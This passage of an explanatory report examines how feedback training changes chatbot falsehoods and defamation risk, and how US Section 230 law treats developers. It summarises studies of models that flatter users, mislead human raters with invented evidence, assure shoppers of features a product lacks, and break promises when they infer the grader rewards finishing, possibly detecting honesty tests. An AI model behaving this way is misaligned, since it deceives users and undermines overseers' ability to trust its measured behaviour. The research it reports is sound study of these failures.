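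That last property depends on which penalty is used. Damani and colleagues compared this formula with one that uses a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score predictions. On a simple prediction task, the logarithmic version taught the model to give an invalid answer nearly every time and report zero confidence in it, which made its calibration almost perfect but its accuracy zero. The squared penalty gave 34 percent accuracy with good calibration. The logarithmic version failed because its penalty for honest uncertainty can be larger than the reward for being right. A model with a 10 percent chance of success would earn about −0.22 on average if it tried to answer correctly and reported its confidence honestly, but 0 if it gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported zero confidence.

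Good calibration does not by itself reduce the number of false statements. A chatbot that accuses a man of embezzlement and adds that it is 30 percent confident has still made the accusation. Someone has to decide how confident the model must be before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to follow a stated confidence target, where an earlier method needed a separate model for each penalty. A company could in principle use such a model to require more confidence for a claim about a crime than for one about a film's release date. *CalibraRL* (2026) rewards the model for accurate confidence and for abstaining, with the abstention reward depending on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed.

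### Long answers

It is harder to improve long answers without making them worse in some other way. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 to write out its reasoning before giving a long answer. Their reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support. R is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer useful. The researchers tried the parts in different combinations, and averaged the results over six tests:

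| Rewarded for | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 44% |
| Accuracy and detail | 75% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 37% |
| Accuracy and usefulness | 68% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54% |

The version with the best factual scores was the least useful because it had learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues chose the version in the last row as their main model. Compared with the original, it made about half as many unsupported claims and somewhat more supported ones.

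The improvement from 45 to 68 percent came only partly from the reward. The researchers first trained the model to imitate reasoned answers they had selected for accuracy, which raised the share of supported claims to 56 percent. Reinforcement learning then added 12 points. Learning to reason does not by itself explain the gain, since two well-known reasoning models made more unsupported claims than similar models that do not reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had 45 percent of its claims supported, compared with 55 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

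*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a similar reduction from its simpler all-or-nothing reward. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 62 to 38 percent, and the average score on ten tests of other abilities stayed about the same. DPO, trained on answers that software had scored for accuracy, lowered the share only to 53 percent. Chen and colleagues got much better accuracy from DPO, with 68 percent of claims supported, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 38 percent of the time. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned to avoid mistakes by writing very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too small.

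Software did the fact-checking in both experiments. Chen and colleagues did not have people verify the results because checking one long answer by hand costs an estimated $4. They acknowledge that training against an automated checker may teach a model that checker's quirks, so they used different models for training and final evaluation. The measured improvements are large enough that some real gain is likely, but its exact size depends on the checkers.

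### Current models

Commercial models have become much more reliable on hard factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test was released in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy. Scores on published and unpublished questions were almost identical across 86 models, so companies do not appear to have inflated their scores by training on the published ones.

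The leading models still differ a great deal in how readily they guess. Published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and gives no complete answer to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 right, but its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gives about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more false ones.

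Newer models sometimes abstain less than older ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when it answers factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, was more cautious. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, it answered 12 percent of the questions in a multilingual test incorrectly and replied that it was unsure on 55 percent.

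OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relies on press coverage of OpenAI's documentation, gives average hallucination rates of 16.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In its announcement of the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the evaluation scores are the maximum at any level of effort, so a user may get different results at a particular setting. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who point out that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the model's system card how it ran its tests.

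None of these comparisons between commercial models isolates the effect of feedback training. Successive models can also differ in size, training text and reasoning, and some can search the web. Artificial Analysis suggested in 2025 that Grok 4's high accuracy might come from its size. The smaller experiments are better evidence that training for truth reduces errors. The commercial results show how low error rates have become when developers combine all their methods.

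### Harmful requests

Feedback training has also reduced harmful output, though early results depended heavily on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told the models to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because the training had made it better at following instructions.

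For GPT-4, OpenAI added training aimed at dangerous requests. More than 50 outside experts tried to provoke harmful answers, and the company used some of what they found as training data. It also used a version of GPT-4 to grade answers against a human-written rubric. The grades rewarded the model being trained for refusing dangerous requests and for answering safe ones. The second reward was necessary because an early version had refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

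The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content, and that it followed OpenAI's policies 29 percent more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. These comparisons again do not separate the effect of feedback training from other differences between the models. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 on these kinds of requests, so feedback probably accounts for much of the change.

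A model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing more requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones. The tests are useful for comparing models, but OpenAI built them from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

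### Claims about real people

Tests that ask for biographies come closest to measuring defamation. A common one has 183 prompts, each asking for a biography of someone with a Wikipedia page. Two of the experiments on long answers report results for biographies:

| | Incorrect or unsupported claims | Correct claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Qwen3) | 76% → 46% | 8.8 → 8.6 |
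| Chen and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | 74% → 53% | 10.3 → 14.8 |

In the first experiment, the average biography shrank from 30 claims to about 14, and nearly all of the lost claims were wrong. Both results are substantial improvements, but about half of what the trained models wrote about people still lacked support. These are small models, and larger ones store more facts, but a larger model can still make many unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues found that only 40 percent of the biographical claims from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, were supported, compared with 47 percent for their trained model of 8 billion. DeepSeek-V3 gave more correct facts per biography, however.

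The people in these tests are famous enough for a fact-checker to find documents about them. Training has the same bias. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* discarded any training prompt for which it found fewer than three usable documents. This is sensible when the reward depends on documents, but it would exclude most questions about private individuals.

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist who notes that he is not a public figure, has asked many models about himself. Several made no errors. GPT-5.1's answer contained two factual errors, and one large Qwen model's answer was that no widely recognized person had that name. That answer could not defame him, but it gave the user no information. His results cover only one person, who has a public research record, and a model's answers can change from one day to the next, as they did in Walters's case.

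Biography scores also treat all errors alike. A wrong birth year and an invented criminal conviction each count as one incorrect claim, so a model could improve its score by getting more dates right while falsely accusing people of crimes as often as before. Serious false accusations may also be too rare for these tests to detect. If a model falsely accused someone in one of every 10,000 biographies, a test with 183 prompts would have less than a 2 percent chance of catching one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, a company would need to check about 30,000 biographies and find no false accusations.

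## Why do errors remain, and when does feedback add to them?

Feedback training makes high-scoring answers more common, even when they are false. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a confident falsehood or to answer "I don't know", and 60 percent of annotators prefer the falsehood because it sounds better informed. With β = 0.5, the odds of the falsehood rise from 1 to 1.5², or 2.25, so the model gives it 69 percent of the time. With β = 0.25, the figure is 84 percent.

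Hiring more annotators might not help. A majority vote cancels random slips but magnifies an error that most annotators share. If five people judge the pair independently and each has a 60 percent chance of preferring the falsehood, the falsehood wins the vote 68 percent of the time. Training on those votes with β = 0.5 would raise the model's rate of falsehoods to 82 percent.

### Errors that raters miss

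Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that companies often pay annotators by the item, which gives them a reason to hurry. But extra time doesn't always keep annotators from missing errors. They cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

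If raters miss some errors, training might teach a model to make the kind they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and 35 hired evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on public comparisons of chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

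| | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41% → 65% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 30% → 48% |

RLHF barely changed the models' accuracy. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, which made the error easy to spot. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented statistics and quotations more convincing. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect errors from the models' internal activity, using a technique that had worked on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The technique did little better than chance on their models.

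The experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In roughly 87 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was right.

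Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it did not get less accurate as its reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, since human judges in an earlier experiment couldn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

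The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but together with the rerun it is much better evidence that a judge without the source rewards persuasion. An annotator who rated ChatGPT's summary of the gun-rights complaint without opening the complaint would be in the same position as that reward model. Giving the judge the story was a large part of the fix. Wen and colleagues had found something similar when they trained a model on the correct answers. It became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

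### Answers that agree with the user

Some false answers score well because they tell people what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behavior, called sycophancy, in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When they challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes gave up correct answers, even ones they had called highly certain. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

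To see whether human judgments were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. Annotators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was one of the best predictors of their choices. They also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, but training can enlarge a small preference. If annotators chose the agreeable answer 56 percent of the time, a model that initially gave it half the time would give it 62 percent of the time after training with β = 0.5.

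The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a common misconception, and compared the model's scores for a truthful answer and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It favored the truthful answer much more often when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also chose the truthful answer less often as the misconceptions got harder.

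Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same reward model picked less sycophantic answers, though there was still plenty of room for improvement. When the researchers generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model rated a sycophantic answer highest about 75 percent of the time. A perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25 percent of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

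It is hard to say how much sycophancy comes from feedback training. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Selecting answers with the reward model reduced two forms. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished assistants. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did. That training includes imitating demonstrations, so the result does not show that human comparisons alone are responsible. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

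This matters for false accusations because many users already suspect someone when they ask. A user convinced that a neighbor has a criminal record may keep pressing a chatbot after it correctly replies that it has no information about one. A model that yields to this pressure can confirm the accusation.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it three days later because of sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

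The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users can also favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks their ratings probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

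OpenAI's checks before the launch also relied partly on whether users liked the update. A small group tried it and seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It also disclosed that it had used its tests for fabrication and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat fabrication and deception as possible reasons to block a launch.

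The episode is stronger evidence about user ratings than about paid annotation. Chandna and colleagues likewise accept that optimizing for user feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues showed the same for annotators. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the ratings. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that companies would turn to free data from users to save money, and that this data can be biased.

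#### Training for satisfaction alone

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a more extreme case, in which the training rewarded a shopping assistant for satisfying the user immediately. The shopper could see only the prices and wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. In some cases its information showed that the product had the feature, in others that it lacked it, and in the rest the information was missing. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

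| What the assistant knew | Told the shopper yes, before RLHF | Told the shopper yes, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A test limited to products that had the feature would have shown that RLHF made the assistant more accurate. RLHF did harm in the other two cases, and it did the most when the assistant had no information. A chatbot is in much the same position when someone asks it about a stranger.

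Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same products to estimate its beliefs about them. They concluded that the training had weakened the link between those beliefs and what the model told the shopper more than it had made the beliefs less accurate. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

The assistant also made more statements that were true but misleading, called paltering, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering did more harm to shoppers' decisions after RLHF than before, and became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. A paltering answer could get a perfect score on a fact-check that examines each claim separately.

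The training goal in this experiment was unusually narrow. The effects were smaller across 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, where each of the four kinds of misleading language became about 8 to 10 percent more common. One possible remedy is to collect the rating later. A shopper who discovers that the product lacks the feature will probably rate the conversation differently from one who has just heard good news. Several of the same researchers have proposed simulating this hindsight during training.

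### Tests that reward guessing

Human raters are one reason that models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests developers use to compare models also keep models fabricating after later training, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining favors a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know." The tenth scores conversations from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an honest abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Letting a model look things up reduces fabrication but does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better on average by guessing.

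Their mathematical result about rare facts can make fabrication look unavoidable. A simplified version of their model has questions with one correct answer each and no pattern linking the answers, like birthdays. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

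error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The share of facts seen only once, s, indicates how many facts the training text leaves out. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The term δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. If s is 20 percent and there are 100 million training examples, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model's error rate must be at least 18 percent minus δ.

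Because of its last term, δ, the bound does not show that an assistant free to abstain must fabricate at any particular rate. If a model answered "I don't know" to every birthday question, δ would be at least 18 percentage points, so the inequality would still hold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could avoid fabrication entirely by abstaining on everything else.

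The survey of tests shows what the tests reward, but not how much developers train their models to do well on them. The experiment in *TruthRL* supports the underlying mechanism, since right-or-wrong scoring eliminated abstention and produced the most wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt confidence thresholds, but they did not test the proposal. A few specialized tests that penalize errors, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, may not be enough if the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

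### Lost calibration

Feedback training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. OpenAI published an early example in 2023. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to possible answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct, but the match was worse afterward. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of these results as evidence that base models tend to be calibrated, while models with later training may not be.

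Feedback can make a model overconfident even if every annotator is right. Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct 70 percent of the time. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 70 percent. Annotators who always prefer the correct answer will choose A in 70 percent of comparisons, so if the reward model can't tell the questions apart, it learns a reward difference of log(7/3). With β = 0.5, training raises the odds of A from 7/3 to (7/3)³, or about 12.7. The model then answers A 93 percent of the time, though A is correct only 70 percent of the time.

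This helps someone who wants a single best answer, since A is the better guess. It does harm when a developer or an output filter treats the model's probability as a sign of reliability. A filter that allowed an accusation only if the model gave it a probability above 90 percent would have blocked answer A before the training and allowed it afterward.

A model's wording can mislead people in the same way. Casper and colleagues suggest that if confident answers in the training data are more often correct, the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself. They also explain why a narrower range of answers can be desirable. A model that is 90 percent sure the answer is yes should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth.

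The GPT-4 result comes from one model trained with one recipe, and reinforcement learning does not always damage calibration. For example, the squared penalty that Damani and colleagues tested produced good calibration.

### Models that try to please the grader

A model can score well in training because it does what its developer wants or because it works out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training.

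The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different authorities wanted from the model. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had made an explicit promise and could finish only by breaking it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

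| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents gave the two authorities opposite preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one authority's wishes, the model tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. With opposite preferences, a model could not follow both the grader and the leadership. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

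The late version of o3 was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The same trend appeared in the combined results of 14 coding tests, where the grader's preferences concerned harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. In a separate experiment, a model trained specifically to cheat on tests shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

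These experiments have limited bearing on false statements about people. The grader was an automated process, the tasks involved code, and the o3 versions had not been through the safety training that a company would normally add before release. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. But if a released model behaved this way, it might detect a test of honesty, and its results might not predict how it treated users when it detected no grader. That would weaken any rule that relied on a measured error rate.

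More training of the same kind may not remove the behavior, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns the same reward as an honest one. Højmark and colleagues cite one partial fix, which is to rewrite the training prompts so that their instructions more closely match what the grader rewards. This reduces the problem but can still have unwanted effects on other tasks.

### What better feedback can fix

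Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which a developer could address with better practice, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They describe the boundary as soft. Mistakes that annotators make from haste, inattention or lack of information are tractable, because a company can pay for more time and supply the relevant documents. Casper and colleagues also class the loss of calibration as tractable.

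They consider it a fundamental problem that people cannot reliably judge answers to difficult questions and that persuasive answers can mislead them. They also consider the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them fundamental. A reward model that captured human approval perfectly would still reward a falsehood that people approved of, and stronger training would produce more of it. They do not use "fundamental" to mean incurable, though. A developer can reward a model for matching an answer key or a set of documents, which does not depend on whether an annotator finds the answer convincing. Rewards of this kind reduced errors the most in the experiments on truth-directed training.

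Comparisons also carry little information about how serious an error is because, as Casper and colleagues note, a choice between two answers does not show how strongly the annotator preferred one. If annotators reject an answer with a wrong birth year 95 percent of the time and one with an invented conviction equally often, the reward model learns the same penalty for both. More comparisons would only measure that penalty more precisely. To penalize the invented conviction more heavily, the developer has to collect a different kind of judgment or set the penalty directly.

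Casper and colleagues stress that a model can behave badly in new situations even if every reward during training was correct. A model that optimizes for the grader's approval may be an example. Determined users can also get false output from a well-trained model.

Persuasive errors, sycophancy and guessing depend much more on what the developer chooses to reward. The same reinforcement learning algorithm can train a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer or to assure a shopper that a product has a feature it lacks. A rule based only on whether a company had used human feedback would treat these cases the same. The GPT-4o update would have easily met such a rule, because its rewards included a source of human feedback that the previous version's had not.

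## Does US law discourage developers from using human feedback?

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update relied partly on ratings from users, who can favor agreeable answers over accurate ones. Hired annotators with time and sources are better placed to catch falsehoods, but Henderson and colleagues argue that using them carries a legal risk, a "conundrum" they find in two areas of law. When a company pays people to shape a model's answers, the answers look more like the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. When a company corrects its model, its records may help a plaintiff prove that the company knew what the model could do.

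The argument that developers could lose immunity by using human feedback looks weaker than it did in 2023, because recent rulings suggest that they have no immunity for text their models write. The argument about knowledge is stronger, mainly in suits by public figures. In suits by private people, using human feedback may help developers defend against negligence claims.

### When a company becomes responsible for content

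Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from another "information content provider." The statute defines that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same statement, and a company that helped develop it can't escape liability by arguing that a user started it.

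Most websites do something to their users' posts, such as sorting or shortening them, so courts had to decide how much involvement makes a site lose immunity. They ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court denied the website immunity for drop-down menus that offered allegedly discriminatory options, but upheld immunity for a blank "additional comments" box because the site had not asked users to put anything unlawful there.

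The same court refined the test in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a suit against the review site. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), an article by the legal scholar Jess Miers, quotes the court's distinction between steps a publisher must take to display content, which do not forfeit immunity, and "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable", which does. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another appeals court considered the short extracts that Google's software places under search results. The court acknowledged that an extract could count as a separate creation, but found Google immune because the text came entirely from other people's pages.

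ChatGPT's false summary about Mark Walters looks quite different from a Google extract under this test, because ChatGPT supplied the part that could damage his reputation, the accusation of embezzlement.

### Four designs

Henderson and colleagues apply these cases to different ways of building a chatbot:

| Design | Where the words come from | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mostly new text | Unlikely |
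| Quotation only | Existing pages, word for word | Likely, unless the selection changes the meaning |
| Retrieval with paraphrase | Documents that the model rewords and combines | Uncertain |
| Feedback-trained model | Mostly new text, shaped by annotators or users | Doubtful, especially with hired annotators |

A base model writes new sentences, so a company will struggle to attribute them to anyone else. But models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and they can copy material from a prompt. For example, if a user types in a false accusation and asks the model to reword it, the harmful content comes largely from the user.

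A system that can only quote resembles the Google search feature in *O'Kroley*. If it repeated a libel or a passage encouraging suicide, the company might still be immune because someone else wrote the words. But quoting can also introduce an error, as when Google's search feature took a medical page's list of things not to do during a seizure and presented it as advice. Henderson and colleagues think courts would be less inclined to grant immunity in such a case.

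Paraphrase makes it harder to tell which parts of an answer came from the sources. In Bing's summary of the aerospace educator and the convicted terrorist, each account was accurate, but the way Bing joined them created a falsehood. A model can also invent a claim found in none of its documents and make it more believable by attaching a citation. A court would have to work out how much of each answer came from the sources and whether that part caused the harm.

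Henderson and colleagues liken contractors who write and refine a model's answers under a company's instructions to writers producing material for the company's own website. They see ratings that users give without the company's direction as more like third-party content. The law may therefore favor the feedback that a company controls least. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing a large amount of harmful speech.

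Annotators may not, however, contribute to a falsehood in the sense relevant under *Kimzey*. An annotator who ranks "I don't know" above an accusation adds no text to the model's answers and makes the accusation less likely. If the model still produces a similar accusation later, the annotator's choice did not supply what made it defamatory. A company that rewarded confident accusations would be in a worse position, closer to that of Roommates.com with its menus. A court that applied the test carefully would consider both who gave the feedback and what it encouraged.

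### Is there any immunity to lose?

Losing immunity could increase a company's liability even if its model became much more accurate. Suppose 100 people sue over a model's false accusations, and each has a 10 percent chance of winning, or a 1 percent chance if the company can claim immunity. With immunity, the company expects to lose one case. Now suppose feedback training cuts the number of accusations and suits by 60 percent, about the reduction in wrong answers that three-way scoring achieved with Llama, but also makes the company lose its immunity. The company now expects to lose four of the remaining 40 cases, four times as many as before.

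A company that had no immunity to begin with would lose none by using feedback, and its expected losses would fall from ten cases to four. Henderson and colleagues think a base model would usually lack immunity, so their argument applies most strongly to a company choosing between a feedback-trained chatbot and a system that only quotes. They worry that the law will push designers toward quotation. Copyright law discourages this, because Section 230 does not cover copyright claims and a system that relies heavily on particular sources has a weaker fair use defense. A system limited to quotation also can't do much of what people want from a chatbot, such as drafting a letter.

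Miers argued in a 2023 article that ChatGPT does have immunity, because it produces nothing until a user enters a prompt and builds its answers from text other people put online. She compared the prompt to the blank comments box on Roommates.com, and ChatGPT's answers to Google's extracts. Courts had also protected the search terms that Google suggests as a user types. In a comment below the article, she conceded that the argument about remixing other people's text was not the strongest. She preferred the argument that the user who enters the query creates the content.

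That argument works best when the user asks for something unlawful. It works badly for cases like the gun-rights lawsuit question, where the journalist wanted an accurate summary and did not mention embezzlement.

Miers also gave a policy reason for immunity that closely matches the concern of Henderson and colleagues. She warned that without immunity, companies might stop building safeguards, because the safeguards would be imperfect and users could provoke unlawful answers to sue.

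Justice Neil Gorsuch took the opposite view of Section 230 during the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, content that goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. He then asked the lawyer to assume this was right as the premise for a question about YouTube. The Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

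Chris Cox, who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, was more definite. In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023), an interviewer asked him about a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student. Cox replied that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that." Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reports that Wyden agrees with him about generated text. Their opinions don't bind courts, and they concern a technology that didn't exist when Congress passed the law in 1996.

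Miers has since changed her mind. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she describes chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. She now considers developers at least partly the creators of their chatbots' output, which puts them outside Section 230, and she wants a new immunity designed for generative AI. Her reasoning gives the conundrum some support, since feedback training is one of the main ways developers control chatbots. But commercial chatbots have generally been through such training already, so a developer that used less of it would probably still fit her description.

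#### Rulings on AI-written advertisements

The most informative recent rulings concern fraud. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two decisions that a federal judge in California issued on March 24, 2026. In both cases, the plaintiffs lost money after scammers advertised worthless investments on Meta's platforms.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and generated images for the advertisements. The judge refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He reasoned that the tools would not have produced the wording without the scammers' suggestions, but that it was "still the creation of Meta." In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge granted Meta immunity because the scammers alone had chosen the false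 content.

Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover material a model newly creates. On that reading, a company would lose immunity for an advertisement because its model wrote the words, whether it used a base model or one trained with human feedback.

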